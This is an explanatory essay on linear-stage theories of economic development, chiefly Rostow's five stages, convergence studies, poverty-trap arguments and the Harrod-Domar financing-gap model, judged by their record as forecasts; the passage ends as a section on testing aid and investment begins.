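# Linear-Stage Theories of Technological and Economic Progress and Their Record as Forecasts

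## What a stage theory claims and how to test it as a forecast

In a linear-stage theory, all cases pass through the same steps in the same order, so a follower's position today predicts its future. In the 1960s the World Bank's chief economist named seven African countries with the potential to grow by 7 percent a year. That growth did not come. *Africa's growth tragedy* (Easterly and Levine) describes the region's record from 1960 to 1989 as a tragedy of unfulfilled potential.

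Most theories of this kind describe how poor countries become rich. Others describe the development of political systems, the spread of technologies or, more recently, the levels of ability that people expect AI systems to pass through. All of them use the history of the leaders to predict the future of those behind them.

Writers have arranged history in stages for more than two centuries. Many eighteenth-century thinkers held that societies move from hunting to herding to farming to commerce. *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development* (Deaver, 1970) lists Adam Smith's stages as these four followed by manufacturing. In the nineteenth century the German economist Friedrich List drew up five stages, starting from "original barbarism". Bruno Hildebrand thought List had generalized too much from Britain and proposed instead that an exchange economy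 is followed by a money economy and then a credit economy. Karl Marx's sequence ran from primitive communism through slavery, feudalism and capitalism to socialism and communism. In the first edition of *Capital* Marx wrote that a less developed country could see its own future in a more industrial one, but by the French edition of 1872–5 he had limited this claim to countries already on the industrial path. After the Second World War American social scientists continued the tradition with modernization theory, the view that poorer societies would follow the economic, social and political path of the industrial West.

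Modernization theory flourished from the late 1950s through the 1960s, while the European empires were breaking up and the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for the allegiance of the new states. Its proponents wanted to explain why some societies had become "modern" (prosperous, socially mobile, civically engaged and secular) and what would make the others modern too. They also wanted an answer to Marx, and Walt Rostow, the American economic historian whose five stages are the best-known version of the theory, subtitled his book *A Non-Communist Manifesto*. The theory also had an egalitarian side. After the Indian uprising of 1857 and the Morant Bay uprising in Jamaica in 1865, many Victorian liberals had come to doubt that Europeans and their colonial subjects were on a common path. The modernization theorists revived the idea of a common path, and with it the assumption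 that one country's past is evidence about another country's future.

### Five claims in one theory

A stage theory consists of five claims, and any of them can be false while some of the others are true, yet people tend to accept or reject the theory whole. Suppose an economist in 1950 studies three rich countries and finds that each depended first on farming, then on textile mills, then on steelworks and finally on offices. The economist announces that this is the path of development.

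A stage theory with a fixed order claims that no country skips a stage or goes through the stages out of order. If the theory puts steelmaking before office work, a country that moves into office work without ever having made steel refutes it.

Universality is the claim that every country follows the path. An island that lived by fishing in 1950 might still do so in 2000, having grown rich by selling fish. This would contradict universality but not the order of the stages, because the island never started on the path. The economist might reply that the theory only covers countries with good farmland. That restriction is reasonable if the economist stated it in 1950, but adding it in 2000 would be making an excuse for a failed forecast.

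The claim that countries do not return to an earlier stage is wrong if a country loses its steelworks in a war and its people go back to farming for two generations, even if the country later goes through the same stages again in the same order.

A stage theory can also make a claim about timing. The three leaders each took about thirty years to get from the first mill to the first steelworks, so the economist expects the next country to take about thirty, but it takes ninety. Although the claims about order, universality and the absence of reversal still hold, anyone who lent money on a thirty-year schedule loses money. A theorist who makes no claim about timing can also dismiss every counterexample by saying that the country has not reached the next stage yet.

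Last, a stage theory claims that a known cause moves a case from one stage to the next. Suppose the economist believes that mill profits pay for steelworks. Two countries have equally profitable mills, but the owners build steelworks in one and buy country houses in the other. Profits were evidently not enough, and if the second country's government subsidized mills to get steel, it wasted its money.

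Forecasting a country's next stage requires that the stages come in a fixed order, apply to every country and never reverse. Predicting when the country will reach that stage also requires a claim about timing, and advising its government requires a claim about what causes countries to move between stages. A forecaster can easily establish the order among a few leading countries and then go on to give dates and advice that depend on claims nobody has checked.

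All of this assumes that an observer can tell which stage a country is in. Deaver reports the requirements that the economist Simon Kuznets set for any stage theory. Each stage must have testable features that its countries share and that, at least in combination, occur in no other stage. The theorist must explain how each stage grows out of the one before and leads to the next, and must name the countries the theory covers. Kuznets added that it is not enough for one stage to follow another in time, and that calling the earlier stage a "preparation" for the later one is no explanation. If historians can recognize a period of preparation only because growth followed it, nobody can recognize one in advance, and the stage is useless for forecasting.

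### From a description to a forecast

A sequence of steps that three countries went through only describes their past. To make it a forecast, the theorist matches a new country to a point in the sequence and predicts that it will do what the leader did next. If the follower today looks like the leader in 1850, and the leader had a national railway network by 1880, the follower should have one within thirty years.

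Placing the country in a stage requires a present-day measure. Deaver, for example, borrowed a ranking of 49 countries that combined infant mortality, illiteracy, investment and the share of farming in output, and sorted them into five levels of development. This is a sensible way to get around the lack of old statistics. But a ranking always puts countries in order, whether or not they are moving along the same path, so the fact that a country ranks tenth doesn't imply that it will ever resemble the one ranked ninth. Barrett (2026), in *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, makes a related complaint about AI-readiness rankings, in which outside institutions choose the measures and African countries come out near the bottom.

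Predicting the follower's future from the leader's past also requires that the two face similar circumstances. The philosopher Karl Popper thought such prediction was hopeless for whole societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes his argument that science mostly yields conditional predictions of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because they know the laws, they know that the conditions hold, and the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human societies are not isolated and do not repeat themselves. Popper thought apparent laws of history are usually trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change. He also argued that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge, and so cannot predict the history that knowledge will shape.

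The argument from knowledge seems weaker against a stage theorist than against someone predicting the whole human future. A poor country mostly adopts techniques that already exist elsewhere, so much of its future knowledge can be examined now. The argument from isolation is stronger. The first industrial country had no industrial country ahead of it, but every later one develops while the leaders are already selling cheap manufactures, lending money and licensing machines. This might speed up its development, slow it down or lead it somewhere else. Kuznets similarly faulted Rostow for neglecting when a country starts and how far behind it is then.

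### Samples made only of winners

Another problem arises even earlier, when theorists identify the path by studying the countries that reached its end. What goes wrong is clearest in research on convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster per person than richer ones and the income gap narrows.

William Baumol's *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1986) compared productivity in 1870 with growth up to 1979 in sixteen countries for which Angus Maddison had compiled long-run figures. The countries that started lower grew faster, by enough to erase almost all of the initial gaps. De Long's *Have Productivity Levels Converged?* (1987) pointed out that the sample guaranteed this result, because Maddison had chosen countries that had developed successfully. It included Norway, Canada and Italy but not Spain, Argentina or Ireland. If every country in a sample ends up rich, the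 ones that began poorest must have grown fastest, and this would be true even if most of the world's poor countries had not grown at all.

The remedy is to choose countries by how they looked at the start of the period. De Long set the cutoff at Finland's 1870 income, the second-lowest among Maddison's sixteen countries. This removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain, for a total of twenty-two. As evidence that the added countries were serious candidates, De Long pointed to investors who had risked their own savings on the expectation that such countries would do well. All six non-European countries in the new sample were among the ten that received the most French and British investment per head before the First World War.

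The spread of incomes (the standard deviation of the logarithm of income) among Maddison's sixteen countries shrank by 1979 to 35 percent of its 1870 value, but among the twenty-two it did not shrink. De Long also considered how errors in the 1870 data could create false convergence. If a historian underestimates a country's 1870 income, the country appears both poorer at the start and faster growing than it was. If the 1870 figures contain no errors, poorer countries in the larger sample did still grow faster, though with a lot of scatter. On De Long's preferred assumption, that the errors are about as large as the variation the regression leaves unexplained, growth had no relation to starting income.

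Baumol accepted the basic criticism. However, De Long's figures stop in 1979, and Ireland has since become a rich country. Believers in convergence could say, perhaps rightly, that Ireland was merely late, but they would then be giving up the claim about timing. Nobody in 1870 could have used the theory to distinguish Ireland's prospects from Argentina's.

Dowrick and DeLong judge that successful catching-up has been the exception worldwide, confined to some regions and periods. Whether this has changed recently is still disputed. Michael Kremer and two colleagues reported that modest convergence has replaced the earlier lack of it. Acemoglu and Molina (2022) replied that this result comes from leaving out country fixed effects, the regression terms that account for each country's lasting advantages and handicaps.

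Selection undermines claims about causes in the same way. Suppose all three of the invented economist's rich countries protected their mills with tariffs. This is very little evidence that tariffs made them rich until someone counts the countries that had tariffs and stayed poor. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are a real example. Economists single them out for study because they grew fast, so it is hard to say how remarkable their growth is.

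### Rules for keeping score

To be scored, a forecast must name a quantity, a place and a date, as in "Income per person in this country will double by 1985." "This country has the potential for rapid growth" can't be scored because no outcome would contradict it. *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, a 2016 update of Rostow's scheme, includes the forecast that less-developed countries like China are unlikely to provide world economic leadership. Scoring that forecast would first require choosing a measure of leadership and a year.

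The forecast also needs something to beat. A naive forecast is a simple benchmark that requires no theory, for instance that every country will grow at the world average rate. (It has to be the average known on the day of the forecast; using the later average would give the benchmark information that the theorist did not have.) Suppose that a theorist expects three countries to grow by 6 percent a year, and they actually grow by 5, 1 and 0 percent. The theorist's errors are 1, 5 and 6 points, an average of 4. Someone who knew nothing and said 2 percent for all three has errors of 3, 1 and 2, an average of 2. A common summary is the skill score:

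skill = 1 − (average error of the theory ÷ average error of the naive forecast)

Here the score is 1 − 4/2 = −1, and a score below zero means the theory did worse than no theory. But people will remember the first country, where the theorist was much closer.

Forecasting is hard even for experts. *Expert Political judgment* (Collins) summarizes Philip Tetlock's study of professional forecasters, who typically had a doctorate and twelve years of experience. They beat undergraduates, but they barely outperformed a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the interviewer recalls Tetlock's observation that an attentive reader of The New York Times can at least hold their own against the experts. Stage theories are even harder to test because they forecast over decades, which gives theorists plenty of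 time to reinterpret what their forecasts meant. For this reason, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets in advance and keep scorecards that reward those who honor them.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, such as a policy or an investment rate: "if this country invests 15 percent of its income, it will grow by 5 percent a year." If the country invests that much and stagnates, the forecast has failed. If it never invests that much, the forecast has neither failed nor succeeded. The forecasting site Metaculus follows this rule by scoring only the forecast whose condition turned out to be true. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below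 $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance at 56 percent if the search engine Bing reached a 5 percent market share by March 2024, and at 44 percent if it did not.

The rule is fair but open to abuse. Forecasters must record the condition beforehand, and observers must be able to check it without looking at the outcome. "If the country adopts sound policies" fails this test when the only evidence of unsound policies is that growth did not arrive. How people used the forecast also matters. A planner who writes 5 percent growth into a national budget is in effect forecasting, unconditionally, that the investment will happen. If forty of forty-five countries never reach the investment rate, those forty cases count as errors in the planner's forecast but not in the conditional one.

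## Rostow's five stages of economic growth

In the autumn of 1958, on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rostow gave a series of lectures on industrialization to Cambridge undergraduates, which he developed into a theory of modern history in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). The theory is convenient to test because he made definite claims about the order, universality, timing and cause of the stages. He also held that growth, once properly started, becomes a society's normal condition. He called the stages an arbitrary and limited way of looking at history in the book's introduction, but in the fourth chapter he assigned dates to thirteen countries.

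### The stages and their timetable

The first stage is the traditional society, where output per head is limited because people lack modern science or do not apply it regularly. Rostow put the Chinese dynasties and medieval Europe in this stage, and conceded that little can be learned about such different societies by grouping them together. These societies still changed as farmers cleared land, improved irrigation and took up new crops, and as populations rose and fell with harvests, wars and plagues. But three-quarters or more of the workforce had to grow food.

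In the second stage a society acquires the preconditions for take-off. Farming becomes productive enough to feed growing towns, and the country builds railways and ports and earns or borrows enough foreign currency to import machines. Rostow also thought an effective national state was almost always necessary. Britain developed its preconditions from within, but elsewhere the usual trigger was an intrusion by a more advanced power, and the humiliation led soldiers, officials and merchants to modernize. Rostow called this reactive nationalism and considered it at least as important as the profit motive.

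The take-off comes next and lasts two or three decades, during which growth becomes self-sustaining. Rostow required three conditions for it. Productive investment must rise from about 5 percent of national income or less to more than 10 percent. One or more substantial manufacturing industries, which for Rostow included the modern processing of timber, meat or milk, must grow fast. The country must also have, or quickly acquire, political and social institutions that spread growth from these industries to the rest of the economy and keep it going. The investment figures come from a simple formula that converts an investment rate into a growth rate.

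The condition about institutions can rule out a take-off even when investment is high. The Belgian Congo invested 21.7 percent of its net product in 1951, more than double the threshold, yet Rostow did not count this as a take-off. The investment accompanied large export industries, and he judged that the domestic basis for steady growth was missing.

In the fourth stage, the drive to maturity, a country invests 10 to 20 percent of its income and extends modern technology from a few industries to most of the economy. A mature economy can produce, in Rostow's words, "not everything, but anything that it chooses to produce". The last stage is the age of high mass consumption, when cars, household appliances and services become the leading sectors. Rostow suggested Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913–14 as the turning point for the United States. He noticed that Americans were having larger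 families and considered adding a sixth stage based on this, but decided that one country was too little evidence.

Rostow thought that a society takes about sixty years to go from the start of take-off to maturity. The table below combines the take-off dates in *Etapas do Desenvolvimento Econômico* (1961), the Brazilian edition of his book *The Stages of Economic Growth*, with the maturity dates in his 1959 article of the same title.

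| Country | Take-off | Maturity | Years from start of take-off to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 1850 | 67 |
| France | 1830–1860 | 1910 | 80 |
| Belgium | 1833–1860 | no date given | |
| United States | 1843–1860 | 1900 | 57 |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | 1910 | 60 |
| Sweden | 1868–1890 | 1930 | 62 |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 1940 | 62 |
| Russia | 1890–1914 | 1950 | 60 |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | 1950 | 54 |
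| Argentina | from 1935 | | |
| Turkey | from 1937 | | |
| India | from 1952 | | |
| China | from 1952 | | |

Apart from France, the intervals are very similar, which Rostow found odd. In a footnote to the article he admitted that he had no argument or evidence to explain it. In the book he tentatively suggested that sixty years gives compound interest time to work on the capital stock and allows three generations to grow up expecting growth. He added that nobody should be dogmatic about the exact length.

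The sixty-year regularity depends heavily on how Rostow dated the stages. He acknowledged that it could be argued either way whether France, with its large and technically backward peasantry, was mature in 1910. The United States of 1900, which he counted as mature, included a South whose own take-off he put in the 1930s. The starting dates are just as flexible. Rostow remarked that if he had defined take-off by the period of fastest industrial growth, Britain's would start in 1819, America's in 1868, Sweden's in 1890, Japan's in 1900 and Russia's in 1928. With his maturity dates unchanged, the intervals from take-off to maturity would then be 31, 32, 40, 40 and 22 years. Another reasonable definition of take-off would therefore have given a forecaster a timetable about half as long.

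### Four forecasts

Nine of the thirteen take-offs were already over when Rostow dated them. They are a weak test, since a historian who already knows that Germany industrialized will find a take-off somewhere. The other four, in Argentina, Turkey, India and China, amount to forecasts. Rostow's rule of sixty years from take-off to maturity implies that Argentina would mature in about 1995, Turkey in 1997, and India and China in 2012.

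Rostow wrote that it remained to be seen whether Turkey had made the transition to steady growth, and that it was too early to judge India and China, though he thought both were too committed to modernizing to suffer more than temporary setbacks. He was more confident about Argentina, whose take-off he considered broadly successful despite some structural problems.

Maddison's estimates of income per person allow a rough check of Rostow's forecasts. Between 1950 and 2001, the world average almost tripled. Argentina's income per person grew by only about 60 percent, nearly all of it before 1973. Income per person rose to between three and four times its 1950 level in Turkey, a little more than three times in India and about eight times in China.

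By 2001 three of the four had grown faster than the world average, though India only narrowly, and the forecast Rostow was surest of had failed. Rostow's dates were much less accurate. A take-off is supposed to establish steady growth within two or three decades. By 1973, two decades after India's supposed take-off began, its income per person was less than 40 percent above the 1950 level, while the world's had nearly doubled. China had roughly kept pace with the world, but only after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Both countries grew much faster later, China after its leaders began market reforms in 1978 and India from the 1980s.

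Rostow might have objected to using income as the measure. In *Walt Whitman Rostow*, a later essay looking back on his career, he argued that economists should judge how modern an economy is by how much of the available technology it uses efficiently. He complained that ranking by income put India and China, with their sophisticated industries, in the same category as Mali and Haiti. India in the 1960s looks better on his measure. But his own account of the take-off includes a clear rise in output per head, so income is a fair test of it.

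Rostow's list omits South Korea and Taiwan, which both outgrew all four countries on it in the second half of the century. He also sorted some poorer countries by their investment rates. He placed Thailand in the lowest group, with net investment probably below 5 percent of national product, and the Philippines, at 6.4 percent, among countries attempting a take-off. By Maddison's estimates, Thailand's income per person grew about eightfold between 1950 and 2001, while that of the Philippines a little more than doubled. Rostow's doubts about the Belgian Congo's institutions were a better guide than its investment rate would have been, since the country was poorer in 2001 than in 1950.

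### The jump in investment

Rostow's theory implies that the share of income invested should roughly double within a couple of decades at each take-off he dated. Kuznets, who helped build the national accounts that economists use to study long-run growth, found that the share rose gradually where figures exist, with no break to distinguish the take-off from the years before and after.

In a table of Kuznets's figures in Rostow's own book, Sweden's net investment was 3.5 percent of net national product in the 1860s, 5.3 percent in the 1870s, 6.6 percent in the 1880s and 8.1 percent in the 1890s. It passed 10 percent only in the first decade of the twentieth century, when it reached 11.6 percent. Rostow had dated the Swedish take-off to 1868–1890. The investment rate nearly doubled in that time, but it was still well below the 10 percent threshold at the end of it, and its largest rise came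 afterward. Canada fits better. Its rate was 4.0 percent in 1900 and 10.6 percent in 1920, which suits a take-off between 1896 and 1914, although it had already been 7.1 percent in 1870.

Deaver reports that Kuznets called the evidence "not conclusive" but judged that it did not seem to support Rostow's account of the take-off. Long series exist for only a few countries, almost all of them Western, and they seldom begin before the date assigned to the take-off. The earliest figures, which matter most here, are also the least reliable.

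Rostow replied that his critics had made too much of the investment rate. He argued that a rise in investment is "at least as much the result" of earlier growth in the leading sectors as its cause. Fast-growing mills and railways earn profits, their owners reinvest them, and the national investment rate goes up. He blamed the misunderstanding partly on the habit among economists in the 1950s of treating investment as the independent variable that sets growth. His 1959 article had already called the definition of take-off by an investment rate of at least 10 percent "essentially tautological", so his reply was not simply a concession to his critics.

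The reply defends Rostow's history but undermines much of his forecast. If growth in the leading sectors comes first, a rising investment rate shows that growth is already happening. A government that raises only the investment rate, with taxes or foreign loans, cannot be sure that growth will follow. Deaver summarizes a related complaint by the economic historian Albert Fishlow, who saw two theories of take-off in the book, one about particular industries pulling others along and one about the national savings rate, and objected that Rostow never said when to use which. Fishlow also disputed an example Rostow used for the industrial theory. Rostow credited American railways with creating a machinery industry before 1860, but Fishlow pointed out that almost all the locomotive builders grew out of firms that already made machines for textile mills and steamboats.

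At a 1960 conference on the take-off in Konstanz, the growth theorist Robert Solow asked Rostow to specify his theory's rules of behavior, parameters and initial conditions. Rostow answered that in one sense the problem might not be soluble, because growth comes from interacting economic, social and political changes. He named some requirements, including a minimum stock of transport and similar facilities, and business people ready to adopt new methods. But he gave no number for the minimum and no way to count the business people in advance. John Habakkuk, another economic historian, concluded that observers can identify a take-off with confidence only in retrospect. His example was Turkey, where Rostow had dated the take-off to 1937 and, more than twenty years later, was still waiting to see if it had happened.

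### Substitutes for missing preconditions

Kuznets attacked the third stage, and the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron attacked the second, arguing that countries that industrialize late find substitutes for some of what the leaders had instead of acquiring all of it first. British factory owners in the eighteenth century could finance small mills from their own profits and those of their partners. German industry started later, when the best technology needed much more capital, and large banks supplied it and often supervised the firms. In Russia, where savings were scarcer still and people trusted banks less, the state raised the money through taxes and placed orders with the factories.

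Gerschenkron also expected that the further behind a country was at the start, the faster its industry would grow once it got going, and the more it would favor big plants and heavy industry over consumer goods. On this account, a latecomer's starting position helps predict how its path will differ from the leader's.

Some of this is compatible with Rostow's text. He wrote that there was no single pattern of take-off, and his leading sectors ranged from cotton in Britain to timber in Sweden. He also described land reforms in Japan and Russia that moved income from landlords to people and governments who would invest it. Still, he claimed that the preconditions come first. Habakkuk found that even this did not fit Rostow's newest cases. Farming should improve before a take-off, but it improved late in the decade after India's take-off had supposedly begun, and in the middle of China's.

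Gerschenkron's argument weakens pessimistic forecasts more than optimistic ones. If every precondition is required, an adviser who finds one missing can conclude that the country will not grow yet. If substitutes are possible, the adviser must also show that none is available, which is much harder. Optimistic forecasts do not become any safer, because a country may fail to find a substitute. Gerald Meier, an economist at Stanford, worried about this possibility. The poor countries of the 1960s were starting from lower incomes than the early industrializers had, both absolutely and relative to the rest of the world, and many had only recently become independent.

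### Poverty traps and take-offs after 1950

Interest in Rostow's model revived around 2005, when the United Nations, the British government and the economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that the poorest countries were in a poverty trap, in which poverty itself prevents growth. People too poor to save cannot build up capital, and a little investment achieves nothing because, for example, a road is useless without its bridges. They argued that a large enough investment would take a country over a threshold and into take-off.

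Easterly (2006), in *Reliving the 50s*, tested this story with Maddison's data for 125 countries from 1950 to 2001, leaving out communist economies and the oil producers of the Persian Gulf. He ranked the countries by income at the start of the period, which avoids studying only winners. Income per person in the poorest fifth rose by a factor of 2.25, against 2.47 for everyone else, and the difference in growth rates was not statistically significant. The middle fifth grew slowest, at 0.9 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for the poorest fifth.

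Growth varied widely around the average. Chad did not grow at all in the half century, while Botswana, the fourth-poorest country in 1950, increased its income thirteenfold. Botswana's growth shows that not all very poor countries were caught in a poverty trap.

The poverty trap looks more plausible in data from 1985 on. From then until 2001 the poorest fifth of countries did not grow, and they fell behind the others by more than a percentage point a year. Sachs drew his evidence from this period. Easterly replied that 11 of the 28 poorest countries in 1985 had not been among the poorest fifth in 1950, so they had fallen into that group rather than been stuck in it. The poorest countries also received much more aid in this period than earlier, which should have helped them escape if the theory were right. When Easterly split the poorest fifth into countries with more and less aid, the two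 halves grew at about the same rate, although one received two to five times as much aid as a share of income. This comparison is not decisive, because donors may give more to countries that are doing badly.

Easterly found only nine take-offs in 127 countries, according to *Takeoffs* (Aizenman and Spiegel, 2007). He defined a take-off as a move from roughly zero growth (between −0.5 and 0.5 percent a year) to lasting, stable growth above 1.5 percent. He considered take-offs plausible mainly for the Asian success stories, and even there they were not accompanied by increases in aid, investment or education spending.

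Colombia shows how easily observers can expect a take-off that does not come. In 1951 the first World Bank mission, to Colombia, declared that a broad attack on poverty could break a vicious circle, after which development could become self-generating. Colombia's income per person had already been growing by 1.6 percent a year for half a century, and over the next fifty years it grew by 1.7 percent a year.

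Easterly treated these results as evidence only against the account in which the poorest countries stagnate until aid starts their growth. The rich countries plainly did leave stagnation at some point in the last few centuries, but they did so without foreign aid and more gradually than that account requires.

### Why growth starts often and lasts seldom

Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik seem at first to contradict Easterly. They found more than 80 periods, starting between 1957 and 1992, when a country's growth sped up sharply and stayed high for some years. They estimate that a country has about a 25 percent chance of such an acceleration in any decade. If the chance in each decade were independent of the others, about three in four countries would have at least one acceleration in fifty years.

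The two counts measure different things. Easterly counted only growth that began from stagnation and was permanent. An acceleration can be temporary, and it can begin in a country that is already growing well, as in China in 1990, when growth rose from 4.2 to 8.0 percent.

Aizenman and Spiegel set their definition between the two. They identified 241 periods of stagnation in 146 countries between 1950 and 2000, meaning five years with average growth below 1 percent. They then asked how often at least five years of growth above 3 percent followed within a decade. The answer was 54 percent of the time. But only 46 percent of those take-offs lasted eight years or more, so that about one stagnation in four led to growth of even that modest duration. In sub-Saharan Africa it was about one in eight. (Forty-one take-offs were still going when the data ended, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.)

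The causes that start growth are often different from those that keep it going. Hausmann and his colleagues found that growth accelerations tend to follow the end of a war, the death of a leader or a change of political regime. Events like these can quickly remove an obstacle to growth. When a war ends, farmers return to their fields and factories reopen, so income can rise for several years before the country needs new industries or better schools. Economic reform predicted which accelerations would last, but not when they would begin.

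Aizenman and Spiegel found nearly the reverse about openness to trade, which made a take-off more likely but did little to explain whether it lasted. Duration depended more on what a country produced. Growth ended sooner in economies that depended on commodities, probably because a fall in export prices could stop it, and lasted longer in economies with larger service sectors. Their results explain only a small part of the variation in duration, and the two studies disagree enough about reform that neither finding is a sound basis for a forecast on its own.

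This evidence is awkward for Rostow because he claimed more than that growth would start. He gave the take-off about two decades so that an economy could prove it would survive shocks and resume growing, and most accelerations since 1950 do not meet that definition. His third condition, institutions that carry growth onward, may well be what the failed cases lacked, but it would not have helped a forecaster in 1960 identify which countries had such institutions. Without a way to recognize them beforehand, a forecaster who sees five years of good growth in a poor country should expect, based on the record, that it will probably not last ten.

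### What defenders have kept

*The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, keeps the idea that countries take off but measures their progress against an economic leader. Britain led first, and its income per person grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1820 and 1900. The United States overtook it in 1901. Other countries take off, catch up and may eventually join the leader. This version addresses one of the older objections by making a country's prospects depend on how far behind it is as well as on its own stage. It also fits the experience of successful latecomers. Aizenman and Spiegel cite work by Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott on how long countries took to double their income after reaching a tenth of the 1985 American level. The median was 45 years for countries that reached that level before 1950 and 15 years for those that reached it later.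 The comparison leaves out countries that never reached a tenth, so it shows how fast latecomers catch up when they do, but not how many will.

The poverty trap is easier to defend for households than for countries. Some families can stay trapped in poverty while the national average rises, and Easterly's tests, which use national averages, could not detect this. The mechanism is also more plausible for households, because a poor family cannot use its children's future skills as collateral for a school loan, whereas a government can usually borrow at least some money.

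Clare Balboni and colleagues tested the idea in *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), using a program in rural Bangladesh that gave livestock, mostly cows, to randomly chosen very poor households. They followed 6,000 households over eleven years. Families whose assets after the gift exceeded a certain threshold accumulated more and moved into better work, while those still below it slid back. Sachs described the same kind of threshold for whole countries. But the household threshold is of little use for forecasting national growth, since a country with many trapped households can still grow, as the poorest fifth of countries did after 1950.

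### Rostow in Washington

Rostow's ideas reached the United States government well before anyone could test them. In the 1950s he and Max Millikan, the director of MIT's Center for International Studies, campaigned for more development aid, and in 1957 they published their case as *A Proposal: Key to an Effective Foreign Policy*. They wanted poor countries to modernize without violence or a turn to communism. John F. Kennedy was among the senators who took up the cause, and he adopted it fully as president in 1961. That year Rostow joined the administration as a deputy national security adviser. He later chaired the State Department's Policy Planning Council, then served as Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser until 1969.

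The theory's claim that a country could grow by itself after takeoff was especially useful to people asking Congress for aid money. It implied that such a country would eventually stop needing cheap loans, so aid would end.

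## Growth projections based on investment and aid

Agencies asking for aid money had to say how much each country needed to reach self-sustaining growth. In the 1950s economists gave them a short formula for calculating the aid required to meet a growth target. Rostow's claim that investment must pass 10 percent of income for a take-off is based on the same formula, and economists at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were still using it in the 1990s.

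### How the calculation works

Suppose a country has to add $3.50 worth of machines, roads and buildings to produce one more dollar of output a year. Economists call this figure the incremental capital-output ratio. If the ratio is v, then investment of I raises yearly output by I ÷ v. Dividing by total output, Y, gives the growth rate:

growth = (I ÷ Y) ÷ v

At a ratio of 3.5, a country that invests 7 percent of its income grows by 2 percent a year, and a country that invests 14 percent grows by 4 percent. Because the formula treats this ratio as fixed, doubling the investment rate always doubles growth.

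Planners use the formula to calculate how much investment a growth target requires. If a government wants 4 percent growth, it needs investment of 4 × 3.5 = 14 percent of income. If its people and firms save 8 percent, the remaining 6 percent is the "financing gap" that donors are supposed to fill. For a country with a national income of $10 billion, the gap is $600 million a year. The growth target is for total income, so if the population grows by 2 percent a year, income per person rises by only about 2 percent.

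The result depends heavily on v, which nobody knows in advance. At a ratio of 5, the same target requires investment of 20 percent, and the gap doubles to 12 percent of income. At a ratio of 2, it requires 8 percent, and there is no gap. Both values lie within the range that economists commonly cited, so the same country might need a large aid program or none.

Under this calculation, a country also qualifies for more aid when it saves less. If saving in the example falls from 8 to 6 percent, the gap grows from 6 to 8 percent. Easterly (1999), in *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, pointed out that a government that expects donors to fill the gap has a reason to keep it open.

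Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, applied the formula to development planning in 1952. A group of UN experts under the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen later treated the capital-output ratio as fairly stable at around 3. In 1966 Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout published the standard version of the gap model, and when Chenery became chief economic adviser to the World Bank's president, the Bank's economists wrote a computer program for it. In the 1971 program, they assumed that investment in one year produces growth in the next.

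By the 1990s more than 90 percent of the World Bank economists responsible for individual countries used some version of the method. In 1996 they set Uganda a growth target of 7 percent and assumed a ratio of investment to growth of 3, which implies investment of 21 percent of income. They warned donors that less aid could harm growth. A study for the Swedish aid agency concluded that Vietnam would have to raise investment from about 20 to 30 percent of income to grow by 9 to 10 percent a year. World Bank economists who did not use the method sometimes felt obliged to explain why. Easterly admitted that he had been on the Bank team that extended its version in the early 1990s.

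### What Harrod and Domar had meant

The formula is usually named after the British economist Roy Harrod and the American economist Evsey Domar. Boianovsky (2015), in *Beyond capital fundamentalism*, objects that neither proposed it for poor countries. Both were writing about booms and slumps in industrial economies, at a time when economists feared that people would save too much.

Domar's 1946 article started from the fact that investment creates demand while workers are building a factory and adds capacity once the factory opens. If demand doesn't keep growing, the new factory stands idle. Domar calculated that to keep all capacity in use, income must grow at a rate equal to the share of income saved times the output each unit of capital can produce. For Domar, this meant that if people saved more, the economy had to grow faster to avoid unemployment, and nothing guaranteed that it would.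 Planners took the same equation to mean that higher saving would produce faster growth.

The planners' reading has some merit. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson argued that thrift gives nobody a motive to invest, but that the formula becomes more meaningful when a government itself decides how much to invest. Boianovsky found that many development economists in the 1950s knew they were adapting the equation to a new purpose.

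Harrod and Domar both came to reject the idea that capital is the main constraint on poor countries. Domar suggested that the capital-output ratio was probably a result of saving and technical progress rather than a cause of growth. In 1966 he wrote that development is "essentially not a capital but a human problem". Harrod warned the same year that adding capital per worker without any other improvement would bring "sharply diminishing returns, and very soon a nil return".

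Diminishing returns are the main theoretical objection to a fixed ratio. A farmer's second tractor adds much less to the harvest than the first. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, a country that raises its investment rate therefore grows faster only for a while, and ends up richer but growing at its old rate. In the long run, the measured capital-output ratio equals the investment rate divided by the sum of population growth and technical progress. A country that invests 30 percent of income, with population growth of 1 percent and technical progress of 2 percent, has a ratio of 10. A country that invests 15 percent, with population growth of 3 percent and the same technical progress, has a ratio of 3. Agency economists routinely read a low ratio as a sign of good investment, so they would have preferred the second country, although its investments need not be any better.

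Easterly offers some guesses about why the formula survived. It is easy to use, and it gives an agency both a number and a justification for it. Anyone accused of relying on an outdated model could answer that all their colleagues did too. An analyst who built a better one would do all the work, while most of the benefit would go to others. Academic economists gain little by testing a theory they already consider discredited.

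### Testing the two links

The calculation assumes that aid turns into investment and that investment turns into growth at a fixed rate. Easterly tested these assumptions separately.

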